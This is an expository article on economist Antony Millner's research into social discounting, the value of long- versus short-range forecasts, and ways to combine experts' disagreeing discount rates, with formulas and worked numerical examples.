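# Antony Millner on long-range prediction and social discounting

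## Who Antony Millner is, and why the social discount rate is disputed

Antony Millner is an environmental economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). He studies decisions whose consequences lie decades or centuries ahead. Much of his work concerns the social discount rate, which governments use to compare benefits today with benefits later. The economic case for cutting carbon emissions, or for building anything meant to last for generations, depends heavily on this rate.

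Millner studied applied mathematics at Cape Town and theoretical physics at Cambridge before moving into economics, and received a doctorate from Oxford in 2010. Two years as a postdoctoral scholar at Berkeley followed, according to the London School of Economics (LSE) profile page, *Antony Millner*. At LSE, Millner was a research fellow of the Grantham Research Institute, a centre for climate economics, and wrote with its co-director Simon Dietz and with Geoffrey Heal of Columbia University. UCSB's profile page, *Antony Millner*, now gives the rank of associate professor, with affiliations to two research networks, the National Bureau of Economic Research and CESifo. It also still lists a post at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most good. The institute closed at the end of July 2025, according to its *History of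 GPI*. In a statement on UCSB's economics department page, Millner describes the question behind most of the research as how we can make good long-run decisions, and what prevents us.

### The Ramsey rule

The social discount rate is the yearly rate at which the social value of a small gain in consumption falls as the gain is delayed. At 3.5% a year, £100 received in thirty years is worth about £36 today.

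Economists often derive the social discount rate by imagining a planner who ranks policies by a theory of social welfare over time. In the standard theory, the planner takes the welfare U(c) that people get from each year's consumption c, divides it by (1 + δ)^t, where t is the number of years from now, and adds up the results. Here δ is the pure rate of time preference, the yearly rate at which the planner discounts welfare only because it comes later.

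A second parameter, the elasticity of marginal utility or η, sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. It also measures aversion to inequality between periods. *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal 2021), a long review published in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2023, offers a way to form an opinion about η. It considers taking a dollar from one person and giving it to another who consumes half as much, with part of the dollar lost in the transfer. The largest loss at which the transfer is still worthwhile is a share of 1 − 2^(−η). Accepting a loss of up to a quarter implies an η of about 0.4, and accepting up to three quarters implies an η of 2. Economists commonly use values between 1 and 4.

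With these two parameters the discount rate follows. An extra unit of consumption in year t is worth U′(c_t)/U′(c_0) times as much as a unit today, before the division by (1 + δ)^t. If marginal utility U′(c) equals c^(−η), and consumption grows at a steady rate g, that ratio shrinks by about η × g a year. Adding the two effects gives the Ramsey rule for a world without uncertainty:

social discount rate = δ + η × g

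Millner and Heal's example is the United Kingdom, with δ at 1.5%, η at 1 and growth at 2%, which gives a rate of 1.5 + 1 × 2 = 3.5% a year. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026) splits the 1.5% into 0.5% for pure time preference and 1% for catastrophic risk, an allowance for large disruptions that ordinary appraisals leave out. Strictly, the British δ is therefore 0.5%. The guidance also lowers the overall rate to 3% after year 30 and to 2.5% after year 75. In June 2026, Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, recommended starting at 3% instead of 3.5%, with assumed growth cut to 1.5%, η raised to 1.25 and δ unchanged.

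Similar discount rates can rest on quite different ethical views. The economist Christian Gollier prefers δ = 0 and η = 2, which with 2% growth gives 4%, less a small deduction because growth is uncertain. If growth has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they become more extreme, the deduction can be very large. Gollier's rate ends up close to the Treasury's, although, unlike the Treasury, he doesn't give wellbeing less weight merely because it comes later.

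That difference matters a great deal for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a major, or the main, consideration in what we ought to do now. The η × g term does not conflict with longtermism. If consumption grows at 2% for a century, people end up about seven times richer, and a further $100 does less for them than it would for us. Accepting this does not require thinking that richer people matter less, and if future people are poorer than we are, the term becomes negative and gives extra weight to benefits they receive. The Treasury applies the same distinction when it discounts effects on health and life at 1.5% instead of 3.5%, on the ground that an added year of life does not lose its worth as incomes rise. A positive δ, however, reduces the weight given to everything that happens to future people, including illness and death.

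Over long periods, even a low discount rate greatly reduces the value of future benefits. At a constant 1% a year, a benefit 1,000 years away keeps about 1/21,000 of its value, compared with more than a third at 0.1%. For a longtermist who accepted a constant δ of 1%, the stakes around the year 3000 would have to be about 21,000 times as large as today's to equal them in value.

### Reading the rate off the market

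One could use a market interest rate as the social discount rate instead of deriving the rate from a planner's preferences. The case for doing so is better than its critics tend to allow, and Millner and Heal discuss it carefully. In a perfect economy, with a market for every good at every future date and in every contingency, each person borrows or lends until one more unit next year is worth exactly what it costs. Since everyone faces the same prices, patient and impatient people end up with the same discount rate at the margin, and firms invest until their returns match it. The market price of a future payoff then reflects both what people think it is worth and what it would cost to provide by other means.

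The second of these, the opportunity cost, matters most. Suppose a public project returns 2% and an equally safe investment returns 4%. A government that cares about the people of 2100 should choose the investment and give them the larger sum. Millner and Heal derive a more general result: a planner who can trade freely at fixed prices gains from a small project exactly when its market value is positive, whatever the planner's preferences.

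They object that such a planner would be rearranging the whole economy's consumption over time without changing any prices. When they allow only small rearrangements, a positive market value is still enough to justify a project by the planner's standards, but a project can also deserve approval without one. Failing the market test therefore doesn't settle whether a project is good, and many of the projects that interest longtermists would fail it.

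Andrew Caplin and John Leahy pointed out in 2004 that people may care about what they have already consumed, even though they can no longer change it. This is one reason a planner might value the future differently from people trading in the market. A seventy-year-old may wish they had spent less at thirty and saved more for old age, but the money has gone, so no purchase reflects that wish. Market behaviour therefore gives no weight to the older self's view of the whole life. Caplin and Leahy found plausible conditions under which the market outcome is the most impatient of all the efficient ones, so giving the older self any weight makes the planner more patient. The argument assumes that an attitude counts towards welfare even if it can never guide a choice. Economists who define welfare by choice will reject that assumption, but they then need to justify rejecting it.

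People not yet born pose a harder problem, because they make no purchases. Millner and Heal model a chain of generations, each of which cares about its own consumption and, with weight β, about the wellbeing of its children. Because those children care about their own children in turn, the living care directly or indirectly about everyone to come. But a planner who also gives later generations any direct weight will be more patient than the living are. If β is 0.5, the living value their children's consumption half as much as their own. A planner who adds a direct weight of 0.2 for the children values it 0.7 times as much. This counts the children twice, once through their parents' concern and once for themselves, which some readers will find odd. The alternative is to equate social welfare with the preferences of people now alive, which Millner and Heal call a "tyranny of the present".

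Prices also reflect people's beliefs, including false ones. Farmland prices in the United States respond to forecasts of climate change, and a 2018 study cited in the review found a stronger response in counties where more people believed in global warming. A planner can correct for factual errors without overriding anyone's preferences. Unlike the arguments about memory and the unborn, this one could raise or lower the discount rate, because investors can be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

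The argument so far assumes markets that mostly don't exist for the far future. The longest government bonds typically run for 30 years, so there is no market price for a safe payoff in 2150, and most of the people who would want to trade in it have not been born. The best substitute comes from property. In Britain and Singapore, buyers can purchase a home outright or on a very long lease, and the difference in price shows what they will pay for ownership that begins a century or more from now. From this difference, Stefano Giglio and co-authors inferred a long-run discount rate of about 2.6% a year, compared with an average return on property of 6%. Millner and Heal take this as evidence that a constant rate, such as the 3% and 7% in the American guidance of 2003, is inconsistent even with the markets it is supposed to reflect. But property is only one risky asset, so the rate inferred from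 it can't be used to value everything else.

Climate change adds a further difficulty. A carbon tax changes the return on investment, and therefore the discount rate. To set the tax, a government has to know how much harm warming does, but the market price of warming is zero. So the government needs a view about welfare before it can know what the interest rate would be with the tax in place.

This matters more over longer horizons. Freeman and Groom got a risk-free rate of 1.875% from an updated Ramsey rule and yields of about 2% from inflation-linked British government bonds, and used each figure to check the other. The two methods currently agree for a project such as a railway. But there is nothing to check the rate against for consequences in the twenty-third century, so it has to rest on the planner's ethics.

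### Should later welfare count for less?

The argument for δ = 0 is that ethical principles should be impartial and the date of someone's birth is an accident, so a given amount of welfare matters equally whenever it occurs. Henry Sidgwick held this view in 1874 and Frank Ramsey in 1928. The economist Roy Harrod called a positive δ "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion". Some who agree, among them Nicholas Stern, still use a rate of around 0.1% a year, but only to account for the chance each year that humanity dies out.

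Against this stands, first of all, a piece of mathematics. If the future has no end, undiscounted sums stop working: one unit of welfare a year for ever and two units a year for ever both add up to infinity. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that cleverer formulas run into trouble as well. No complete and consistent ranking of endless streams of (bounded) welfare can meet all of these conditions:

- it prefers a stream that is better for some generation and worse for none;
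- it is indifferent when a finite number of generations swap places;
- it is continuous, so that minute changes in welfare do not make the ranking jump.

Millner and Heal accept the obvious reply that humanity will not last for ever, but they deny that it helps much, because with δ = 0 the ranking of two policies can depend on the end date one picks, and nobody knows that date. Still, the theorem does not show that welfare is less valuable because it comes later. It shows that impartiality requires giving something up. One option is to give up completeness and accept that some pairs of futures cannot be ranked, which may be tolerable to a moral philosopher but not to a finance ministry that needs one number.

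The complaint about excessive sacrifice can be illustrated by a project that gives a tiny benefit to each of the next T generations. If δ = 0, then however tiny the benefit, some T is large enough to justify the project even if the present generation loses all its welfare. A similar problem arises with savings. With η = 1, as δ approaches zero, the best plan has every generation save nearly everything for later consumption that never happens. With η = 2 and a 5% return, Millner and Heal calculate a savings rate of 97.6%, which they think is too burdensome to ask of anyone.

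That last number sounds worse than it is because it is a share of wealth. Wealth that earns 5% yields an income of a little under 5% of that wealth, so a generation that consumes 2.4% of its wealth is living on about half its income. With η = 4, the same formula has it saving only about a quarter of its income. The burden depends on both δ and η, so someone who holds to δ = 0 can reduce it by choosing a higher η, which gives more weight to the present being poorer than the future. Geir Asheim and Wolfgang Buchholz made the general point in 2003 that any efficient path on which consumption keeps rising is the best path under some undiscounted theory of welfare. The case of the tiny benefit and the enormous T remains a problem, even with a very small positive δ, because the sacrifice permitted can still be extreme.

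Kenneth Arrow saw merit in both sides and thought the conflict lay within morality itself, between treating everyone alike and a person's right not to be merely a means to the welfare of others. In *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen looks for a principled basis for the second, considering whether each generation may favour those closer to it, much as parents favour their children. He argues that the idea is most defensible when the global community decides as a whole, as with climate change. This would justify a positive δ as a permission for us to be partial, but it would not show that the welfare of distant people is worth less from an impartial point of view, which is the claim most longtermists care about.

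A remaining objection is that a planner who sets δ = 0 is paternalistic, because people now alive do discount the future and the planner overrules them. Millner and Heal answer that how people behave does not settle how a society ought to choose. The objection persuades only those who already equate the social good with satisfying living people's preferences, and concern for the unborn was the original reason to doubt that view.

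### What the experts say

Pigou, Solow, Stern and Gollier have supported δ = 0, while Arrow, Samuelson and Nordhaus have opposed it. Millner and Heal doubt that any of these economists made an elementary mistake, so they look for ways to combine the views instead of choosing between them.

The best evidence on how divided the profession is comes from *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018), a survey of more than 200 experts. It found more agreement than the theoretical disputes suggest. The median answer for the risk-free social discount rate was 2%, and over three quarters of respondents would accept that rate. An earlier version by Drupp and colleagues gives a mean of 2.27% and a range from 0 to 10%.

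The respondents differ much more on the parameters behind those answers. Millner and Heal took the respondents' values for δ and η, assumed steady growth of 2%, and calculated what a payoff of $1,000,000 in 100 years would be worth today. It is worth $1,000,000 if δ and η are both zero, and $2 with the most impatient pair, a δ of 6% and an η of 4. That pair implies a discount rate of 14%, which is higher than any respondent recommended. Most of the experts do not apply the simple Ramsey rule when they recommend a rate, so the exercise probably exaggerates their practical differences, but the range of values their stated ethical parameters can produce is still startling.

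## When short-run forecasts are worth more than long-run ones

Discounting a payoff in 2125 assumes that somebody can foresee it, and often nobody can. Millner and the economist Daniel Heyen argue that this frequently doesn't make better long-range forecasts very valuable. They began with *Valuing predictability* (Millner and Heyen 2017). The Global Priorities Institute circulated a later version, *Prediction* (Millner and Heyen 2020), and the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* published it in 2021.

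Millner and Heyen (2021) complain that commentators confuse being uncertain about the long run with needing to predict it. An earlier draft, *Prediction* (2018), retells an extreme case from Kenneth Arrow, who was a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. Statisticians in his unit found that the month-ahead forecasts did no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop making them. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes". Pensions are a less extreme example. A government can change payroll taxes as the decades pass, using the forecasts it has at the time, yet economists have said that judging whether a pension system is sustainable requires growth forecasts several decades long.

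Short-run forecasts would be enough if changing course were free, but it has a cost, and a sudden change usually costs more than a gradual one. That is a reason to want early warning, and Millner and Heyen built a model to find out how strong it is.

### A moving target

Their own illustration is a firm that sells at a market price it cannot influence. In each period one level of output, θ, would be best at that period's price. The firm doesn't know the future values of θ, and nothing it does affects them. It inherits last period's output, X_old, chooses a new output, X_new, and suffers a loss of

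½(X_new − θ)² + ½α(X_new − X_old)²

The part with θ is the cost of missing the target, and doubling the miss quadruples that cost. The part with α is the adjustment cost, which is the cost of changing output. A firm can meet a small increase with overtime, but a large one requires hiring staff, buying machines and finding suppliers. The adjustment cost also rises with the square of the change, so a single jump of ten units costs ten times as much as ten steps of one unit. This assumption favours long-run forecasts, because a firm saves money by starting early. If the cost rose only in proportion to the change, gradual adjustment would save nothing, and short-run forecasts could replace long-run ones completely.

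At the end of every period, the firm receives a new forecast of the target for each future period. Each forecast equals the true target plus a random error, and its precision depends only on its lead time. The firm therefore gets ten forecasts of a target ten periods away, at lead times from 10 down to 1. The errors are independent, so the precisions add. A belief with precision λ has precision λ + τ after the firm receives a forecast with precision τ.

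The model has no final period because, in a world that lasted twenty periods, the firm would get twenty forecasts at lead time 1 and only one at lead time 20, which would bias the comparison towards the short run. Millner and Heyen also assume that the targets in different periods are independent. If they were correlated, a forecast for next year would also carry information about the year after, and its value couldn't be cleanly credited to one lead time. This assumption is harder to accept, because most things people want to forecast, from sea levels to populations, change gradually from their current levels.

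### The best rule

The firm discounts later losses by a factor β per period, so at β = 0.95 a loss next period counts 95% as much as the same loss now. Its best choice is a weighted average of the output it inherited and all the targets it expects:

X_new = a·X_old + b₀μ₀ + b₁μ₁ + b₂μ₂ + …

Here μ_k is the target that the firm expects k periods ahead, and the weights, which sum to one, are

a = [1 + α(1 + β) − √((1 + α(1 + β))² − 4α²β)] / (2αβ)

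b_k = (a/α)(aβ)^k

When α is zero, a is zero too, and the firm aims at the current target. As α grows without limit, a approaches one and the firm stays where it is.

With α = 3 and β = 0.95, the formula gives a ≈ 0.58. An α of 3 is already a high adjustment cost, since even if the firm knew every target perfectly, the variance of its output would be less than 10% of the target's. The current target gets a weight of 0.19, the next one 0.11, the one after that 0.06, and so on. A firm that has been producing 100 units and expects the best output to be 200 from now on would move to about 142. If it expected the same permanent rise to begin five periods from now, it would move only to 102. High adjustment costs make the firm look ahead, but they also make it reluctant to change its output, and it does most of its preparing in the last few periods before a change.

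This rule uses only expected values, so uncertainty does not change it, but uncertainty does affect how well the firm does. When the firm makes a choice, uncertainty about the target k periods ahead has a weight proportional to (b_k/b₀)², which equals (aβ)^(2k), or roughly 0.30^k in this example. Uncertainty about the next period's target counts about 30% as much as uncertainty about the current one, falling to 9% two periods ahead and under 3% three periods ahead. The current target and the next three carry about 99% of the total weight.

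### Two ways to value a forecast

One way to compare lead times is to ask what a very small gain in precision would be worth at each of them, supposing that the firm had no other forecasts. The answer depends on how quickly prior knowledge thins out with distance. Millner and Heyen describe this with a parameter φ: the square of the firm's prior precision is multiplied by φ for each further period ahead. At φ = 1 the firm knows as much about the distant future as about the present, and lower values mean a foggier future. The value of precision at lead time m, compared with lead time 1, is then

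R_m = (β/φ)^(m−1) × [1 − (a²β)^m] / [1 − a²β]

With φ = 0.9 and the other numbers as before, precision at lead time 10 is worth about 2.4 times as much as at lead time 1. This ratio is the product of three factors: 0.63 from discounting over nine extra periods, 2.58 from greater prior uncertainty, since a little information helps more where the firm knows less, and 1.46 from early warning. Whenever φ is below β, the value keeps rising with lead time indefinitely. On this calculation, the commentators who call for better long-run forecasts appear to be right.

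Millner and Heyen treat the calculation as a naive baseline because it values each forecast as if no later one could replace it. To allow for replacement, they give the firm a fixed total of precision to divide among lead times. The firm now puts most of this precision on lead times 1 to 4, even with φ = 0.9, and very little beyond lead time 10, even at the highest adjustment cost in the exercise, α = 8. A larger α moves some precision to longer lead times, but much less than one might expect.

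Short-run forecasts can be worth more because forecasts of the same target accumulate. By the time the firm has to meet a distant target, it has received forecasts of it at every lead time, so a unit of precision added at lead time 10 leaves it no better informed at that point than a unit added at lead time 1. The long-range forecast arrives nine periods sooner, but uncertainty nine periods ahead has a weight of 0.30^9, about 1 in 50,000, so knowing that early barely improves the firm's decisions. Better forecasts at lead time 1 also start to help in the next period, while better forecasts at lead time 10 don't help with the first nine targets.

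Uncertainty about the distant future also matters less than it seemed to. With φ = 0.9, the firm's prior precision about a target ten periods away is 0.59 of its precision about the present. If the forecasts it receives along the way add a precision of 1 on the same scale, a further small gain in precision is worth only about a seventh of what it was worth at the start.

These budget shares come from the 2018 draft. The online appendix to the published article, Millner and Heyen's *Prediction*, has the same formulas for a, for the weights on uncertainty and for R_m, and it tests the budget result under other assumptions. In one test, the firm's prior knowledge of the present is fifty times as precise as all its forecasts combined. The forecasts are then too weak to substitute much for one another, and with φ below β the firm spends more on the long run. Millner and Heyen call a ratio of fifty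 unrealistic, because people's prior beliefs usually come from forecasts of about the same quality. Their argument is fair for weather and climate, but less obviously so for the politics of the twenty-third century, where forecasts may add little to what people already believe.

Discounting also accounts for much of the preference for short lead times. Suppose that α is 3 and that prior uncertainty is the same at every distance. At β = 0.95, by the formula for R_m, the most valuable lead time is 3, and precision at lead time 50 is worth 9% as much. At β = 0.999, the best lead time is still only 6, but precision at lead time 50 is worth 96% as much. A very patient decision-maker would therefore do nearly as well with a long-run forecast as with a short-run one, if the two were equally precise and cost the same.

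Short-run forecasts are rarely worth more than long-run ones. The budget is a mathematical device that assigns the same cost to precision at every time horizon, but long-run precision probably costs more in practice. Forecasters can often improve short-run predictions by measuring present conditions better. Long-run errors tend to come from faults in the models themselves, and correcting those may take a scientific breakthrough. So there is still a practical case for short-run forecasting, even for very patient people, but it then depends on cost, which Millner and Heyen discuss but do not model.

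In the 2017 version of their paper, Millner and Heyen applied the model to real data on Atlantic hurricane forecasts. Between 1970 and 2015, forecasters reduced errors in predicted hurricane tracks at every lead time, and most at the longest. Yet for decision-makers with an α of 1 or less, much of the increase in the forecasts' value came from the modest improvements at short lead times. Improvements beyond 48 hours contribute much only when α is above about 4, and even then those beyond 96 hours account for less than 15% of the increase.

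Part of this follows from the definition of precision as one divided by the variance of the error. Reducing a typical error from 100 km to 50 km adds 36 times as much precision as reducing one from 600 km to 300 km. The example also fits the model rather badly. The model assumes independent targets, but a storm's position on Thursday is a strong clue to its position on Friday, and nobody can make up for a late evacuation the day after. Millner and Heyen dropped the example from the 2018 draft.

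### When long-run forecasts win

All of this depends on being able to revise the choice. In an interview for the American Economic Association, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (AEA 2021), Millner said that poor long-run forecasts are not in themselves a reason to work on improving them, because what matters is how people use forecasts in their decisions. The article contrasts this with farming. A farmer chooses a crop at the start of the season and can't change it two months later if the weather turns out wrong for it. The farmer needs a forecast that extends to the harvest, and an excellent three-day forecast in July comes too late to help.

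Long-run forecasts matter much more when the firm cannot revise its decision. Suppose it could set its output freely once and never again. With the same quadratic loss, its best choice would be a weighted average of all the expected targets, with each period's weight β times the previous one's. At β = 0.95, targets ten or more periods away would receive 60% of the weight. When the firm can keep adjusting its output, with α = 3, those targets receive about 0.25% of the total weight on targets.

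Many real decisions lie between these cases. A town can raise a sea wall later, but each round of building has a large fixed cost, so it will build rarely and in big steps. Millner and Heyen could not solve the model with fixed costs, but they guess that discounting would then largely determine which lead times matter, as it does for once-only choices. If they are right, the dispute over the social discount rate matters for these decisions too, because a town that discounts at 1% a year has much more use for a forecast of sea levels in 2100 than a town that discounts at 5%.

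Millner and Heyen are fairly optimistic about local adaptation to climate change as a whole. Climate models predict long-run global changes well, but their predictions for particular places are much less certain, which scientists have called a barrier to planning. Millner and Heyen argue that a city can adapt well without knowing its climate in 2090 if it can revise its flood defences, water supply and building rules every few years. Their argument is persuasive for building rules but less so for a reservoir, which is hard to change once built.

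### The bearing on longtermism

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have discussed two well-known doubts about prediction that longtermists face. *Washing out* is the possibility that an act's predictable effects fade with time, perhaps so fast that its near-term effects determine whether it was worth doing, however large the future is. *Cluelessness* is the worry that we can't tell whether an act's total effects, including the remote and unintended ones, are good or bad on balance. Millner and Heyen discuss neither doubt in the 2018 draft, and their model doesn't settle either one.

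The philosopher Christian Tarsney points out that some predictions about the far future are easy, such as that there will still be more than a hundred stars in the observable universe a billion years from now. But this doesn't help anyone decide what to do, because the number of stars doesn't depend on the decision. A longtermist needs to predict the difference that an act will make. The firm in the model never faces this problem, since its targets move independently of what it does. Millner and Heyen similarly think the model represents local adaptation to climate change fairly well, but not the global effort to cut emissions, because those cuts change the climate that everyone is trying to predict.

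The results shouldn't be read as evidence for washing out, because the model assumes that the firm can always correct its earlier choices. Under that assumption, the effects of today's choices fade quickly. With α = 3, a difference of one unit in today's output leaves a difference of 0.58 in the next period, 0.06 after five periods and 0.004 after ten. Longtermists looking for acts with lasting effects focus on cases where correction is impossible, such as human extinction or a political system that nobody can remove.

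Cluelessness resembles the firm's situation even less. The firm receives unbiased forecasts, knows how precise they are, and knows how much an error will cost. Someone who wonders whether faster economic growth today will make the next thousand years better or worse has none of this information. Frequent short-run forecasts would help only if people could later see the direction of their error and were still able and willing to correct it. The firm's goal stays the same, but over several centuries the corrections would have to be made by other people with their own goals.

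Whether short-run forecasts are worth more also depends on the kind of loss. In the model, producing ten units too many is as bad as producing ten too few, and the firm can recover from either. Neither assumption holds for a catastrophic loss. A precise forecast of an asteroid impact is worth little a week beforehand but a great deal thirty years beforehand, when there is time to deflect it.

Even so, the model is useful to longtermists because it supports the view that we can sensibly plan for the world of 2100 without being able to predict it, which people sometimes deny, as long as our plans are easy to revise. A foundation that decides its grants afresh every year, or a government that resets pension contributions every five years, can pursue a very distant goal with quite short forecasts, provided it keeps watching and keeps its plans easy to change. In his AEA interview, Millner advised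 people to "keep conscious of the fact that you can always adjust", which is good advice for decisions like these.

Long-run forecasts tend to be worth more for acts meant to last. Someone who wants a nature reserve or a constitutional right to survive for centuries wants it to be hard to undo, which means a high adjustment cost for everyone who comes later. If the founders have misjudged what those people will need, the same protection makes the mistake hard to correct, and no short-run forecast can fully make up for that.

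## How to discount the future when experts disagree

However good its forecasts are, a government must still decide how much the welfare of people a century from now should count, and its advisers may disagree. Suppose three experts set δ, the pure rate of time preference, at 1%, 2% and 6%. A unit of welfare in 100 years is worth 0.37 units today to the first expert, 0.14 to the second and 0.003 to the third. Millner, often with Heal, has looked for ways to reach a decision without declaring two of the three wrong.

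### Averaging theories of welfare

Heal and Millner (2014), in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, liken the choice of δ to views on abortion or the death penalty, where reasonable people can differ. The simplest way to combine such views, which Millner and Heal set out in their 2021 review, is to treat each expert's δ as part of a theory of social welfare and to rank policies by a weighted average of the theories. If the experts agree on everything except δ, a unit of welfare t years ahead counts for

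D(t) = w₁/1.01^t + w₂/1.02^t + w₃/1.06^t

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ sum to one. The combined δ is the constant yearly rate that would give the same result, D(t)^(−1/t) − 1. With equal weights it falls with distance:

| Years ahead | Combined δ | Share of D(t) that comes from the 1% expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 34% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 40% |
| 50 | 2.2% | 59% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 72% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 88% |
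| 1,000 | 1.1% | almost 100% |

The rate falls because the planner averages the values that the experts put on future welfare, not their rates. By year 100, the 6% expert contributes only 0.6% of the total. Further out, D(t) is close to a third of the 1% expert's value, and this fixed factor affects the average yearly rate less as the period grows longer. The combined δ therefore approaches 1% without reaching it. The table shows averages over the whole period from today, but the rate between year 100 and year 101 alone is already down to 1.3%.

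The 2014 paper reaches a similar result with a different method. Its planner divides each year's total consumption among people with different values of δ, so that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. With η = 1 this gives essentially the same combined δ as the simple average, and with a higher η the rate falls more slowly. But the efficient division gives the most patient of our three people 73% of all consumption in year 100, and the least patient 0.5%. That makes sense if δ describes when people want to consume their own share, but much less sense if δ is an ethical view, as Heal and Millner say it is, because an expert who gives less weight to future generations hasn't agreed to be poor in old age. The version in the review avoids this problem by applying every theory to society's total consumption.

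Heal and Millner tried their method on the social cost of carbon, the estimated monetary harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. They gave equal weight to Nicholas Stern's δ of 0.1% and William Nordhaus's 1.5%, and used a climate model that the US government had used for its own estimates. For every η between 1 and 3, the result lay between the estimates from Stern's δ alone and Nordhaus's alone. Any sensible compromise would do that, so the result is better evidence that the method is workable than that it is right.

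The choice of weights is also an ethical question. Adding up theories requires a common scale, and on one natural scale equal weights favour patient experts. A constant stream of one unit of welfare a year for ever is worth 101 units to the 1% expert and about 18 to the 6% expert. To correct for this, Millner and Heal make the weights proportional to δ in their review, which gives 1/9, 2/9 and 6/9 in our example. The combined δ then starts at 4.5% and is still 2.6% at 100 years, although the limit remains 1%. This correction gives very patient experts little weight. An expert with δ = 0 gets none, because they value the endless stream at infinity.

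### Can a group keep to its plans?

Suppose a project would lower welfare by 100 units in year 100 and raise it by 102 units in year 101. A planner today who uses equal weights discounts at 1.3% between those two years and approves the project. In year 100, a planner who uses the same equal weights discounts the following year at 3.0% and cancels it. The ranking is therefore not time consistent, meaning that a plan judged best today may no longer be judged best when its later steps fall due.

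Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv argued in 2015 that a group whose members have different discount factors can't avoid time inconsistency unless one member dictates its choices. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv assume time invariance, meaning that the ranking of future consumption paths does not depend on the date or on what has happened before. They distinguish time consistency and time invariance from stationarity, which concerns only today's ranking. Under stationarity, delaying two consumption paths by a year and putting the same year of consumption before both doesn't change their order. Any two of the three properties imply the third. An average of different discount factors can't be stationary, because its discount rate falls with distance into the future, so it can be time consistent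 or time invariant but not both.

Giving up time invariance means letting the weights change with the date. After τ years, expert i's weight has to be

w_i(τ) = w_i(0)(1 + δ_i)^(−τ) / Σ_j w_j(0)(1 + δ_j)^(−τ)

In year 100 the three experts then have weights of 72%, 27% and 0.6%. The planner in that year discounts the following year at 1.3%, as today's planner expected, and goes ahead with the project.

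Whether this is fair depends on who the members are. Suppose they are business partners who share a fund for life. Millner and Heal show that the shifting weights are equivalent to fixed weights on each partner's lifetime welfare, counted from the day the partnership began. The impatient partner cared most about the early years, and the original plan reflected that. Returning to equal weights every year would let that partner claim priority for the present each time.

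Successive generations have made no such bargain. An official in 2126 who favours a δ of 6% never benefited from the early years, yet would get a weight of 0.6% because someone long dead who held the same opinion cared little about 2126. There is also no obvious year from which to start counting. Millner and Heal therefore find time invariance more plausible between generations. In their review they accept the resulting inconsistency, since people a century apart need not want the same things.

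In 2018, Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke found a way to keep both properties. Their planner has to follow a unanimous preference only when the experts of every present and future generation share it, which is a weaker requirement than deferring to living experts whenever they agree. The planner can then give direct weight to later generations and use a single constant δ. If the experts have the same utility function, δ only has to be below the highest rate on the panel, 6% in our example. If their utility functions are genuinely different, δ has to be below the lowest rate, 1%.

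Direct weight on later generations can only add to the importance that an expert's own theory gives to the future. If the experts have different utility functions, the planner has to match the importance of future welfare separately for each expert, and so must be at least as patient as the most patient one. If they share a utility function, only the total has to match, and the impatient experts allow the planner a higher δ. A small disagreement about utility therefore lowers the ceiling on δ from 6% to 1%. That is a large change to depend on a technical condition, even one that Millner and Heal expect to hold in nearly every real case.

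### Committees and votes

If generations do use fixed weights, each has to allow for what the next will do. In *Discounting by committee*, Millner and Heal (2018) imagine a series of committees in charge of a public asset, such as a sovereign wealth fund, that earns a steady return. Each committee controls consumption only at its own moment and knows that later committees will contain the same mix of opinions.

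With logarithmic utility (η = 1), a committee that averages its members' theories consumes a fixed share A of the asset each year, where

1/A = w₁/δ₁ + w₂/δ₂ + w₃/δ₃

A single planner with δ equal to A would do the same. When the weights are proportional to δ, A is the ordinary average of the three rates, so the committees act as if δ were 3%.

Every committee considers this outcome wasteful. By each committee's own measure of welfare, the best fixed share for all committees to consume is 1.8%, the harmonic mean of the members' rates (one divided by the average of 1/δ). But no committee can bind its successors, and none gains if it alone cuts consumption.

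If each committee instead votes on how much to consume now, and correctly expects later committees to vote too, the outcome is the plan that the median member, whose δ is 2%, would choose. If the asset earns 4% a year, it grows about 2.7-fold in a century under averaging and 7.4-fold under voting. The 1% and 2% experts both prefer the voting outcome to the averaging one. Millner and Heal prove that a majority always does, whatever weights the averaging uses.

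Voting can also do better than averaging by the averaging committee's own measure. With weights proportional to δ, voting is sure to do better if the median lies between the harmonic mean and the ordinary mean. Here the harmonic mean is 1.8%, the median is 2% and the ordinary mean is 3%. The committee's welfare peaks at the harmonic mean and falls as the shared rate rises above it, so 2% is better than 3%. The rates in the survey by Drupp and colleagues also meet this condition, because a few very high answers pull up the ordinary mean. For a panel with rates of 1%, 5% and 6%, averaging does better because the median (5%) is above the ordinary mean (4%).

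A vote also doesn't reflect how far apart the members are. If the most patient expert came to favour 0.01% instead of 1%, the result would still be 2%. A longtermist on such a committee has one vote and can affect the outcome only by moving the median.

### Planners who may change their minds

Averaging requires someone above the experts to choose the weights. Millner's approach in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (2020) does not. Each planner keeps their own theory but is *nondogmatic*, meaning they accept that their views on time preference may change and give weight to the views they may come to hold.

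Take two views, one that multiplies next year's welfare by 0.99 and one that multiplies it by 0.95. If p is the chance that a planner keeps the same view for another year, their measures of social welfare are

V₁ = U(c) + 0.99 × [p·V₁′ + (1 − p)·V₂′]

V₂ = U(c) + 0.95 × [p·V₂′ + (1 − p)·V₁′]

where V₁′ and V₂′ are next year's measures. With p = 1 the planners are dogmatic and disagree for ever. With p = ½ they both see everything beyond next year through the same even mixture. The first planner gives welfare s years ahead a weight of 0.99 × 0.97^(s−1), and the second gives it 0.95 × 0.97^(s−1). After the first year both multiply by 0.97 a year, which is a δ of about 3%.

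Because each further year mixes the views again, the two also converge for other values of p, but more slowly. If p is 0.975, so that a planner changes view about once in 40 years, the shared long-run δ is 2.4%. As p approaches one, it falls to about 1%. Even a tiny chance of adopting the patient view gives that view some weight, and this weight fades more slowly than the other view's, so the patient view dominates in the distant future.

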